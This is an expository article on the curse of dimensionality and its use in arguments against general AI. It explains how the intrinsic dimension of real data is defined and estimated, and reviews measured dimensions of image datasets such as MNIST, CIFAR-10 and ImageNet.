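# The intrinsic dimension of real data and the curse-of-dimensionality arguments against general AI

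## The curse of dimensionality and the argument built on it

One of the oldest difficulties in machine learning, where programs learn skills from examples, is the curse of dimensionality. Without further assumptions, the data or computation needed to learn or search grows exponentially with the number of variables. A small photograph has thousands of variables, one or more for each pixel, and an ordinary situation in life has more than anyone could list. Several authors have argued from such facts that machine learning cannot produce artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine as broadly competent as a person. The strength of these arguments depends largely on the intrinsic dimension of real data, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary near a typical point, regardless of how many values record each point.

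### Learning a function from examples

A function assigns an output to every input. *Learning Without Training* (O'Dowd, 2026) uses the weather as an example, with location, humidity, wind speed, temperature and many other variables as inputs and the weather that follows as the output. Other tasks can also be described as functions. A program that reads handwriting takes the brightness values of an image and returns a letter or digit. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might follow.

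Nobody can write these rules down, so the learner has to approximate them from training data, a collection of n inputs paired with their correct outputs. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. For numerical outputs, it is usually the mean squared error, the average of (correct output − model's output)² over the examples. Training nearly always uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from a guess at the parameters and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the loss fastest. Test error is the average loss on examples from the same source that were not used in training, and a model generalizes if its test error is low.

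Training loss and test error can differ greatly. A program that memorized its examples would have zero training loss but no way to handle new inputs. O'Dowd notes that, for most real models, we still don't know how to find the parameters with the lowest training loss, or how close they are to the parameters with the lowest test error.

### Counting cells

The most cautious way to learn a function is to divide the range of inputs into cells and collect an example in each. With ten cells per variable, this takes 10 examples for one variable, 100 for two, and 10^D for D variables. D is the ambient dimension, the number of values that record one data point. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits, D is 784, so the method would need 10^784 examples, far more than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

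Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who founded dynamic programming, ran into this count in the 1950s while studying how to plan many decisions in a row. This was a search problem, with no data to learn from. The classical method was to list every sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and keep the best. Ten options at each of twenty stages give 10^20 sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called this the "price of excessive dimensionality" and blamed it on "a demand for too much information". A planner needs only a rule for what to do next given the present state, not the whole sequence in advance, and dynamic programming computes that rule.

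Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to the preface of a 1956 technical report, in which Bellman wrote that finding a solution is "definitely not routine when the number of variables is large". Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, recounts Bellman's illustration of the problem. A grid of spacing 1/10 over a cube has 10^10 points in ten dimensions and 10^20 in twenty, too many for almost any computing scheme then foreseeable to search exhaustively. Bellman coined the phrase while recommending a way around this problem.

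Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) proposed a second way around the curse in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*. Storing a function as a table with 100 values per variable takes a million entries for three variables, more than the fast memory of the day could hold, and 10^10 for five. They proposed assuming that the function is close to a polynomial of low degree and storing only the coefficients. For five variables, that means 252 numbers at degree five, or 3,003 at degree ten. Their numerical test agreed with the full table to within 0.02, but the test problem had only one variable, so the full table was already small enough to store. With five variables, the coefficients can replace the table only if the function is in fact close to such a polynomial.

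### The minimax rate

Counting cells overstates the problem a little, because neighbouring cells usually have similar answers and a learner can use that. Statisticians have an exact version. They fix a class of functions, such as all those with a given smoothness s (roughly, how many derivatives are bounded), and look for the minimax rate, the fastest fall in error with n that any method can guarantee for every function in the class. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found it. For the squared error, in D variables, it is

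n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

The error shrinks as a power of the number of examples. That power is close to 1 when the function is very smooth, with far more derivatives than variables, so adding data reduces the error quickly. It falls toward 0 as the variables come to far outnumber the derivatives, and more data then barely help.

The formula is easy to derive for s = 1, which means only that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. A simple method divides the input space into cells of side h and predicts, in each cell, the average output of the examples there. The true function can vary by about h across a cell, which contributes a squared error of about h². The examples are also noisy, and averaging the roughly n·h^D examples in a cell leaves a squared error of about 1/(n·h^D). Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two balance when h = n^(−1/(2+D)), which gives a total error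 of about n^(−2/(2+D)). This is Stone's rate for s = 1, and Stone proved that no method can beat it across the whole class.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of examples for a squared error of ε, which is of order (1/ε)^(1+D/2s). Halving the error therefore multiplies the data by 2^(1+D/2s):

| Variables (D) | Cells at ten per axis | Data multiplier to halve the error, s = 1 | Data multiplier to halve the error, s = 2 |
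|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 64 | 11 |
| 784 | 10^784 | 2^393, about 2 × 10^118 | 2^197, about 2 × 10^59 |

Smoothness helps, but for an image the target function would have to be extremely smooth. It would need about 78 bounded derivatives to bring the multiplier at 784 variables down to 64. Even in modest dimensions, Donoho puts the number of examples needed to estimate a function to within 0.1, assuming only s = 1, in the trillions. If the constant in the formula is 1 and the typical error is 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01), the number needed is 10^(D+2), which reaches a trillion at ten variables.

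Stone's rate is a worst-case result about the hardest functions in a class. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that "min-max" means that for any method, there is some function on which it does no better than the rate. That function can differ from method to method, and it need not resemble anything in nature.

### Examples, parameters and computation

People use the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for three separate problems, and arguments about AI often switch between them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) distinguishes them in its account of the two periods, in the mid-1970s and around 1990, when funding for AI and confidence in it collapsed.

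Stone's theorem concerns examples only. It would hold for a learner with an unlimited computer.

Parameters are a separate matter, because a model may be unable to express the target function however it is trained. The earliest neural networks, single-layer perceptrons, cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, however many examples they receive. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, describes a version of this problem that grows with dimension. Shallow networks may need exponentially many parameters to approximate a general function of many variables, while deep networks can avoid this if the function breaks up into simpler pieces.

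The right parameters must also be found. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that even a very small version of this task is NP-complete: deciding whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all simple on-off thresholds, can correctly classify every example in a labelled set. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Because all the examples are given and the network has few parameters, the difficulty here is entirely computational. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that this too is a worst-case result, and that it does not make the training problems that arise in practice hard.

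The first well-known argument of this type against AI was also about computation. In a 1973 report on the field, the British mathematician James Lighthill blamed its disappointments on what he called a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a knowledge base grows so fast that it cancels any gain in computer power. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that he applied this argument to the early hopes for automated theorem proving. His count is right for a program that tries every combination, but it does not cover one that learns which combinations are worth trying. Not all problems with many variables suffer from the curse, either. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, numerical integration and global optimization do, but convex optimization, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped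 function, does not.

### The argument against general intelligence from learning

The facts about examples suggest a general argument, and critics of machine learning have made several versions of it. The basic argument is as follows.

1. General competence means learning a function over situations that have very many variables.
2. Without further assumptions, learning such a function takes exponentially many examples.
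3. No one will ever have that many examples.
4. So learning cannot produce general competence.

Premise 1 is a fair description of the task, premise 2 is a theorem, and premise 3 is safe if the number is anything like 10^118. But the conclusion does not follow, because premise 2 includes the words "without further assumptions" and line 4 omits them. To make the argument valid, a critic must add that the functions that matter in the world have no helpful structure, or that no machine could exploit the structure they have. Neither claim follows from Stone's theorem, which concerns the hardest function of a given smoothness. The function that takes an image of a handwritten digit to the right numeral is one particular function, and nobody picked it for its difficulty.

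Taken at face value, the premises would also rule out general competence in humans, because the minimax rate applies to every method of learning from examples, including any the brain uses. Yet people become generally competent with a few decades of experience. *The Curse of Dimensionality Problem*, a workshop abstract, describes it as an open question how the human brain handles problems of this kind "with relative ease". Either evolution has equipped people with good assumptions or the world is easier than the worst case, and probably both are true. A critic who accepts this needs a separate reason why machines cannot have the same advantages.

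Suppose the target is a sum of functions of one variable each, which statisticians call an additive model. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) lists this among the structures that bring back low-dimensional rates. With s = 1, halving the error then takes 2.8 times as much data, whether there are ten variables or 784. This gain depends entirely on the assumption. If a learner can assume only smoothness, no method avoids the curse, including deep networks, as the survey *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) emphasizes. Real functions are unlikely to be purely additive, but looser kinds of structure may have the same effect. The function may be a composition of simple parts, or the data may lie on or near sets of much lower dimension than D, a claim known as the manifold hypothesis.

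The published arguments rely mainly on different premises. The no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all possible functions, is premise 2 with every assumption removed. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable, which amounts to premise 2 with computation in place of examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that their proof places no restriction on the distribution of situations and behaviours except a condition on how quickly a computer can sample from it. If that is correct, the weak point of their argument is also that it assumes too little about the distribution.

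In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their argument about learning is a much stronger version of premise 3 and does not depend on the count. On their view, human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that the past record does not represent, so the examples a learner would need do not exist yet, and collecting more of the old ones does not help. Low intrinsic dimension alone would not answer this argument, because Stone derived his rate assuming that new inputs come from the same source as the training data.

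Forecasters who use scaling laws, the measured rates at which a model's loss falls as its data and size grow, treat premise 3 as a question of cost. A developer can afford several halvings of the error if each takes 2.8 times as much data, but if each takes 64 times as much, two halvings take 4,096 times the data.

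## What intrinsic dimension means and how it is estimated

The cell counts behind the curse of dimensionality depend on D, the number of values that record a data point. Dividing the range of each value into ten gives 10^D cells, but if real data vary in only a few directions, most of those cells are always empty and a learner does not need examples from them. Working out how much this helps requires an exact definition of "directions" and a way to count them from a finite sample. The definition is short, but counting the directions is much harder, and some published figures do not measure what they were thought to measure.

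### Probability in a small ball

Take a data point x and draw a ball of radius r around it in the space of all D recorded values. Write μ(B(x, r)) for the probability that a new data point lands inside. If the data lie along a curve, halving the radius halves this probability. If they lie on a surface, halving the radius cuts it to a quarter. In general the probability grows as r^d, and the pointwise dimension is the power d in the limit of very small balls:

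d(x) = lim (r → 0) of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r.

The ambient dimension does not appear in the formula, so a curve has dimension 1 whether it lies in a space of 3 dimensions or 784. Constant factors also drop out, because log r goes to minus infinity as r shrinks to zero, and any fixed number divided by it goes to zero.

Pointwise dimension is defined at a single point, so it can differ from one region of the data to another. For that reason, Hidaka and Kashyap's *On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension* (2013) recommends it over the older correlation dimension, which uses the share of all pairs of points that lie within r of each other. The correlation dimension is one number for the whole dataset, so it hides any differences within it, a defect the paper calls "dimension blindness".

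Another definition, the box-counting dimension, uses the cells of the original argument. It is the power d for which the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover the set grows as (1/ε)^d as ε shrinks. At ten cells per axis, a smooth surface in the space of 784-pixel images occupies hundreds or thousands of the 10^784 cells, depending on its size and shape. The Hausdorff dimension allows covering pieces of unequal size. On a smooth manifold, all of these definitions give the same dimension, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*.

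### The manifold hypothesis in its versions

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space of some dimension d when seen close up. Near any of its points, d coordinates determine the other recorded values. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) uses the surface of a ball of radius 1 as an example. On its upper half, the third coordinate is √(1 − x₁² − x₂²), so the first two coordinates determine the third. The tangent space at a point is the flat d-dimensional space that touches the manifold there, and curvature measures how fast the manifold bends away from it.

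The reach of a manifold depends on how tightly it curves and how close separate parts of it come to each other. It is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 2 has reach 2, because its centre is equally close to every point of the circle. Two flat parallel sheets 1 apart have reach 0.5, although neither sheet bends.

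The strict manifold hypothesis says that the data lie exactly on one manifold with d well below D. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) list looser versions, in which the dimension may vary from place to place, the set may have corners or crossings, or most of the probability may lie only near a manifold. A popular variant replaces the single manifold with a union of separate ones. Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in 2023 that images of different classes, such as different handwritten digits, seem to lie on separate manifolds whose estimated dimensions differ.

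The version in which data lie near a manifold is the most realistic, but it does not fit the definition of dimension well. If the data spread even slightly in all D directions around the manifold, a small enough ball lies entirely inside that spread, so the pointwise dimension is D. This version therefore amounts to the claim that the probability in a ball of radius r grows like r^d when r is larger than the thickness of the data and smaller than the reach.

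Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues collect the arguments for the manifold hypothesis. Random pixel values practically never produce a natural image, so natural images are sparse among all possible images. Slightly deforming a natural image gives another natural image, so the set is in some sense smooth. These observations make a manifold plausible but give little information about its dimension, since a manifold of dimension D − 1 is also vanishingly sparse. Without structure in the data, estimating a distribution takes a number of examples exponential in D, so the success of generative models implies that the data have some structure, though not necessarily that of a manifold. The most direct evidence comes from published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of images, which are far below the number of pixels.

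### Why a finite dataset has no dimension of its own

People often describe intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of parameters needed to describe the data. Binnie and colleagues point out that, for a finite dataset, this number is always one or zero. Some curve, perhaps a wildly winding one, passes through every point, and the points alone form a set of dimension zero. Dimension is a property of the source that produced the data, and inferring it from a sample requires ruling out wildly winding curves in advance.

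A lower limit on the reach rules out curves so interwoven that they look like surfaces or something of higher dimension. *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) assumes a reach of at least 1 and gives sample sizes that guarantee a correct answer for dimensions 1 to 10. With such a limit and no noise, estimating the dimension is easy in principle. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) shows that the best method's chance of picking the wrong dimension falls exponentially with the sample size n, at a rate that depends on the reach.

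In a 2016 paper, Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan showed how to test the manifold hypothesis. The user chooses a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and a tolerated mean squared distance ε between the data and the manifold. From random samples, the algorithm then draws one of two conclusions. Either some manifold of dimension d fits the data to within a constant multiple of ε, with volume and reach within constant factors of V and τ, or no manifold of dimension d fits under limits that are stricter by constant factors. In borderline cases, both are true. The test needs V and τ because a curve that winds enough can fit any data. The result is theoretical, and researchers use much simpler tools to estimate the dimension of real data.

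### What dimension does not measure

Principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which data vary most, and people sometimes take the number of important components as the dimension. This number can be too high for curved shapes. A circle, for example, has dimension 1 but needs two components. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux use a test shape called the deformed sphere, which has dimension d but needs 2d straight directions. Applying the analysis separately to each small neighbourhood brings the component count closer to the true dimension, but the user must choose a threshold below which components are not counted. One common rule keeps those above 5% of the largest. Binnie and colleagues found that this local method appears to give the right dimension every time, mainly because the threshold can be tuned to produce it.

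Compressibility is related to dimension but distinct from it. Recording a point in a d-dimensional set to within an error ε takes about d·log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, so each halving of the error adds d bits. The constant depends on the size and shape of the set, so a very long tangled curve can need many bits per point even though its dimension is 1. A fixed list of a million unrelated photographs has dimension 0, and anyone who already has the list can identify any photograph in it with 20 bits.

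The number of model parameters, N, is another separate quantity, since a network with billions of parameters can learn from data that vary in twenty directions. Some papers on training also use "intrinsic dimension" for the dimension of the smallest random subspace of parameters in which training still succeeds. That number describes a model and its task rather than the data.

### Cases where the answer depends on scale

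The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot used a ball of thread to show how dimension can change with distance. Suppose the ball is 10 centimetres across and the thread is 1 millimetre thick. From across a field, the ball looks like a point, which has dimension 0. At a scale of centimetres, the thread fills the ball, and the dimension is 3. At a few millimetres, a single strand looks like a curve, which has dimension 1. Well below a millimetre, the strand is a solid cylinder, and the dimension is 3 again.

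An estimate from data has the same ambiguity, because the spacing of the sample sets the scale, so more data can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the source is a tightly coiled curve with no thickness. With few samples, a point's nearest neighbours lie on other strands and the estimate is too high. With many, they lie on the same strand and the estimate falls to 1. If the source is instead a gently bending curve blurred by a little noise in all D directions, a small sample gives an estimate of about 1, but a huge one gives something near D because neighbours are then closer together than the scale of the noise.

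Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux measured the effect of noise on eight estimators. They took 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in a ten-dimensional space and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.09 in each coordinate. All eight estimates rose as the noise grew. Two of the best methods on clean data, including the widely used TwoNN, were the most sensitive to noise.

The strict definition is uninformative for discrete data because it gives a dimension of zero. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are only countably many finite texts, so each text that can occur has some positive probability c. A ball of radius r around it always contains at least that probability, so log c / log r goes to zero as r shrinks. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*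 that the true dimension of a language model's internal representations is therefore zero at every layer. They argue against extending this to images because light varies continuously and one image can change smoothly into another, whereas no smooth path leads from one word to the next. That is a reasonable view of images themselves, but the number of possible image files is also finite, so the strict definition gives zero for them too. For both text and images, a positive estimate describes how the points are arranged over some range of distances.

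### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published the most influential estimator in 2004. It uses only the distances from a point x to its k nearest neighbours, T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ T_k, and it assumes that within distance T_k of x the manifold is nearly flat and the data have roughly constant density.

Under that assumption, the k − 1 closer neighbours behave like random points in a d-dimensional ball of radius T_k. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that such a point lies within a fraction u of the full radius is u^d, and the probability density of u is d·u^(d−1). Multiplying the densities of all k − 1 neighbours and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood of a candidate dimension d:

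(k − 1)·log d + (d − 1)·Σ log(T_i / T_k).

The best candidate is where the derivative with respect to d is zero, which is

d = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / T_i).

The estimated dimension at a point is the inverse of the average logarithm of the distance ratios. Suppose the point's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are log(1.0/0.8) = 0.223 and log(1.0/0.9) = 0.105, their average is 0.164, and the estimate is 1/0.164, or about 6.1. Neighbours at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 would give an estimate of about 0.9. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances, which is why more similar distances give a higher estimate.

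An estimate from a single point is unreliable. The formula overestimates d on average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). The usual correction is to put k − 2 in the numerator, which changes the 6.1 to 3.0. The corrected estimate has variance d²/(k − 3), which is infinite for three neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is still about a quarter of d.

Averaging over many data points reduces this error, but the result depends on the kind of average. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the local estimates. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani replied in 2005 that if all the points share one dimension, maximum likelihood requires averaging the inverses of the estimates and then inverting the result. Local estimates of 4 and 12 combine to 8 by the first method and to 6 by the second. The difference is largest when k is small, because one point whose neighbours happen to be almost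 equally far away can produce an estimate in the hundreds, which raises the ordinary mean. Binnie and colleagues tested both averages on 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional shapes. For small k, the ordinary mean was far too high, while the corrected average stayed much closer to 6. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) derives the corrected form separately, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) adopted it for image datasets.

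### TwoNN

Larger neighbourhoods are more likely to violate the assumption that the data within them are flat and evenly dense. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), Elena Facco and colleagues therefore use only each point's two nearest neighbours. Their method, TwoNN, takes the ratio of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest. Under the same assumption, the probability that this ratio exceeds m is m^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension, regardless of the data's density.

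The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve (d = 1), about 1.15 at d = 5, and about 1.017 at d = 40. Solving for d gives log 2 / log(median ratio), a form that appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). In practice, TwoNN fits a line to the whole distribution of ratios, not just the median.

The estimate is more sensitive to small changes in the median when the dimension is high. A median of 1.017 means a dimension of about 41, and a median of 1.018 means about 39. Near d = 5, the same change of 0.001 moves the estimate by only 0.03. This sensitivity matters because the estimator's assumptions never hold exactly, and at d = 40 a distortion of one part in a thousand is enough to shift the estimate by two. If the assumptions did hold exactly, the relative error with n points would be about 1/√n in any dimension,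 or 1% for 10,000 points.

A related method, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the fourth with the second or the 64th with the 32nd. Repeating the estimate with several such pairs shows how the estimated dimension changes with distance. A steady estimate over a wide range of distances is some evidence of a manifold at that scale. Noise is a likely cause if the estimate rises as the distances shrink.

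### Estimators based on diffusion models

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, learn to remove noise from data. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) explains how a well-trained model's error is related to the intrinsic dimension of the data. Suppose we add a little random noise in all D directions to a point on a d-dimensional manifold. A perfect denoiser can remove the part of the noise that pushed the point off the manifold. It can't detect the part that moved the point along the manifold, because the result is another plausible data point. In units of the noise variance, each of the d directions along the manifold contributes an error of 1 and the other directions contribute nothing, so the total denoising error is d.

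Yeats and colleagues also worked out the effect of thickness. If the data spread around the manifold with standard deviation t and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the error is at least

d + (D − d)·t² / (σ² + t²).

For an image with 784 pixels and d = 20, the estimate is 402 when the noise is as large as the thickness, about 28 when the noise is ten times the thickness, and 20.1 when it is a hundred times the thickness. The noise must also be small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature, which is shorter where the manifold bends more sharply. A good estimate therefore requires a radius much larger than the thickness.

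The normal-bundle method uses the same models but counts the directions in which they push noisy points back toward the manifold. There are D − d such directions, so subtracting the count from D gives d. LIDL and FLIPD measure how quickly a model's estimate of the data's density changes as noise is added.

On artificial manifolds of known dimension, with 2,000 points each, the denoising method was sometimes much more accurate than the Levina–Bickel method. For a 128-dimensional manifold in 256 dimensions, Levina–Bickel with 50 neighbours was off by 79 on average, while the denoising method was off by less than 5 at all the noise levels tested. On a 32-dimensional torus, though, Levina–Bickel was off by 3.5, and the denoising method by 4 to 17 with one type of network and about 29 with another. The denoising estimate depends on how well the model removes noise. A weak model leaves in too much,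 which inflates the estimate. A model that had memorized its training points could remove nearly all of the noise, giving an estimate near zero. That is the correct dimension for a finite set of points, but it doesn't measure the dimension of the source they came from.

### What a finite sample can reveal

Distance-based estimators usually underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the shortfall of both the Levina–Bickel method and TwoNN grew drastically as the dimension increased. In Binnie and colleagues' benchmark, most methods did well up to a dimension of about 6 and did poorly above that.

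This is because in high dimensions even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. The table shows the effect for 10,000 points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1.

| Dimension (d) | Median ratio in TwoNN | Rough distance from the centre to the nearest point | Share of the volume in the outer tenth of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 65% |
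| 20 | 1.035 | 0.63 | 88% |
| 40 | 1.017 | 0.79 | 98.5% |

The curse of dimensionality also makes intrinsic dimension hard to estimate. In a unit ball with d = 40, a neighbourhood containing even a small fraction of the points spans most of the ball, and it would take about 10^40 points to bring the centre's nearest neighbour within 0.1. Almost every point also lies near the edge, where it has fewer neighbours than it would in the interior, so the distances don't follow the pattern the formulas assume.

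The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle put a limit on this in 1992 for the correlation dimension, which *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) reviews. A sample of n points contains about n²/2 pairs. If the share of pairs closer than r grows as r^d all the way up to the diameter of the set, then the share within a fraction ρ of the diameter is ρ^d, and at least one pair must be that close for the growth to be measurable at all. Ignoring the factor of 2, this requires

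d ≤ 2·log n / log(1/ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the limit on the measurable dimension is 2·log₁₀ n, which is 8 for 10,000 points and 12 for a million. Measuring a dimension of 40 would take 10^20 points. *Dimensional Reduction in Complex Living Systems* (2021) gives the stricter rule of thumb that measuring a dimension d takes about 10^d points, so 10,000 points would be enough only for a dimension of 4.

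Binnie and colleagues object that the growth law need not hold up to the full diameter, so the Eckmann–Ruelle limit is not a theorem about all data. The limit also doesn't cap estimates from nearest-neighbour methods, because they have no fixed ρ and use whatever distances occur in the sample. In tests by Yeats and colleagues, the Levina–Bickel method came within about 3 of the true dimension for 2,000 points on a 16-dimensional sphere, where the limit is 6.6. With ρ = 0.8, the limit for 10,000 points rises to about 83, but a radius of 0.8 of the diameter is not a small neighbourhood. An estimate of 40 from 10,000 points is an extrapolation from large distances, and it is right only if the data look the same at small ones.

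The estimates are not safe lower bounds either, because noise raises them. Binnie and colleagues also found frequent overestimates on sets of rotation matrices, which have no boundary and curve in many directions.

### Dimension cannot rise through a network

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called a representation, into another. Since 2019, many researchers have estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representations at each layer, and most found that their estimates rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. Some interpret the rise as a phase in which the network forms abstractions, but Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension cannot rise.

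The proof requires only that the function be Lipschitz, meaning that there is a fixed number L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. Nearly all standard neural network components are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz functions. The usual form of self-attention, the operation at the core of language models, is Lipschitz only when its inputs stay within a bounded region, so the theorem holds for language models under that condition.

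The layer sends every point within a small distance r of an input x to within L·r of the output f(x). The ball of radius L·r around f(x) therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. If the input has dimension d₁ and the output d₂, these probabilities scale as (L·r)^(d₂) and r^(d₁), so (L·r)^(d₂) is at least r^(d₁), up to constant factors, for every small r. Since L is fixed, this can hold as r goes to zero only if d₂ is no larger than d₁. A Lipschitz function therefore cannot spread a curve over a surface, though it can flatten a surface into a curve. Some curves do fill a whole square, but the functions that draw them are not Lipschitz, because they stretch short distances by unlimited factors.

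Schulte and Rügamer then repeated the measurements, using TwoNN on several standard image-recognition networks and Gride on three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) with 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. The estimates rose in the early layers of both kinds of network. The true dimension for the language models is zero in every layer, so their estimates were wrong both in being positive and in rising. For the image networks, the rise remained when they analysed each class of images separately, so a union of manifolds does not explain it.

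They traced the rise in the estimates to the distances between neighbours. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios toward 1. For example, if the median ratio comes from neighbours at distances 1 and 1.15, and both move away by 1, the ratio falls from 1.15 to 1.075 and the TwoNN estimate rises from about 5 to nearly 10. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance of the representations is spread over different directions. That measure can rise through a network without contradicting any theorem.

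Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension. This is right for the dimension in the limit of tiny balls, but a rise in the estimate at the scale of the sample can still reflect a change the network makes. For example, 100 points spread over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001 are about 0.01 apart, so the strip looks like a line and TwoNN gives about 1. A layer that stretches the width a thousandfold is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and after it the same points fill a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The strip was already two-dimensional, but the sample was too sparse to show its width until the layer stretched it.

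The earlier finding that very different networks produce the same rise and fall therefore still holds as a description of how they spread out their representations, but not as a count of the dimensions of a manifold. Many of the layer studies treat the estimates for images as lower bounds. If they are, the highest estimate from any layer is also a lower bound for the images themselves, because the theorem implies that the true dimension of the input is at least that of every later layer. The lower figure measured directly on the pixels would then be an underestimate.

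## The measured dimension of images

Phillip Pope and colleagues published the best-known measurements of image data in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, averaging the inverses of the local estimates, to standard labelled image datasets. The handwritten digits of MNIST gave a dimension of 7 to 13, depending on how many nearest neighbours (k) the estimator used. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, gave 13 to 26. ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, gave 26 to 43, although each picture has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each).

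| Dataset | Recorded values (D) | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 | k = 3, rescaled | k = 20, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 3,072 | 11 | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 3,072 | 13 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 | 52 | 45 |

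The gap between the estimates at k = 3 and k = 20 probably comes mostly from the calculation, not the images. Averaging the inverses already removes the bias at small k. Judging by the published numbers, the code also seems to put k − 2 in the numerator, a correction meant for single-point estimates, which halves the result at k = 3 and lowers it by about 5% at k = 20. Multiplying by (k − 1)/(k − 2) undoes this and makes the columns nearly agree for every dataset except ImageNet. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) quotes another group's result of 13.3 to 14.1 for MNIST with the same estimator, which fits the rescaled values. The method's estimates would then be about 14 for MNIST, 27 for CIFAR-10 and 45 to 52 for ImageNet.

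### Checks on images of known dimension

The true dimension of a collection of photographs is unknown, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial images. They used BigGAN, a neural network that turns 128 random numbers into a realistic picture. If all but ten of those numbers stay at zero, the pictures have dimension at most ten, because a network of this kind cannot raise the dimension of its input. The estimates for pictures of basenji dogs made this way were close to 10.

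Other caps gave less reassuring results. With 10,000 basenji pictures and k = 20, the estimate was 5.5 for a cap of 4, 12 for 8, 19 for 16, 28 for 32, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128. The estimates for caps of 4, 8 and 16 are too high, since the true dimension cannot exceed the cap. The estimates hardly change above a cap of 32, so they cannot distinguish a set of 64 dimensions from one of 128. ImageNet's true dimension could therefore be much higher than its estimate of 45.

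A noise experiment supports the same conclusion. Pope and colleagues added random noise once to each CIFAR-10 photograph, and varied the number of noise directions from 256 to 2,560. The noisy dataset must have at least as many dimensions as the noise, but at k = 5 the estimate was 28 with 256 directions and 197 with 2,560, which is nine to thirteen times too low. They attribute this to the small number of samples and to the ordinary differences between photographs, which can outweigh the noise.

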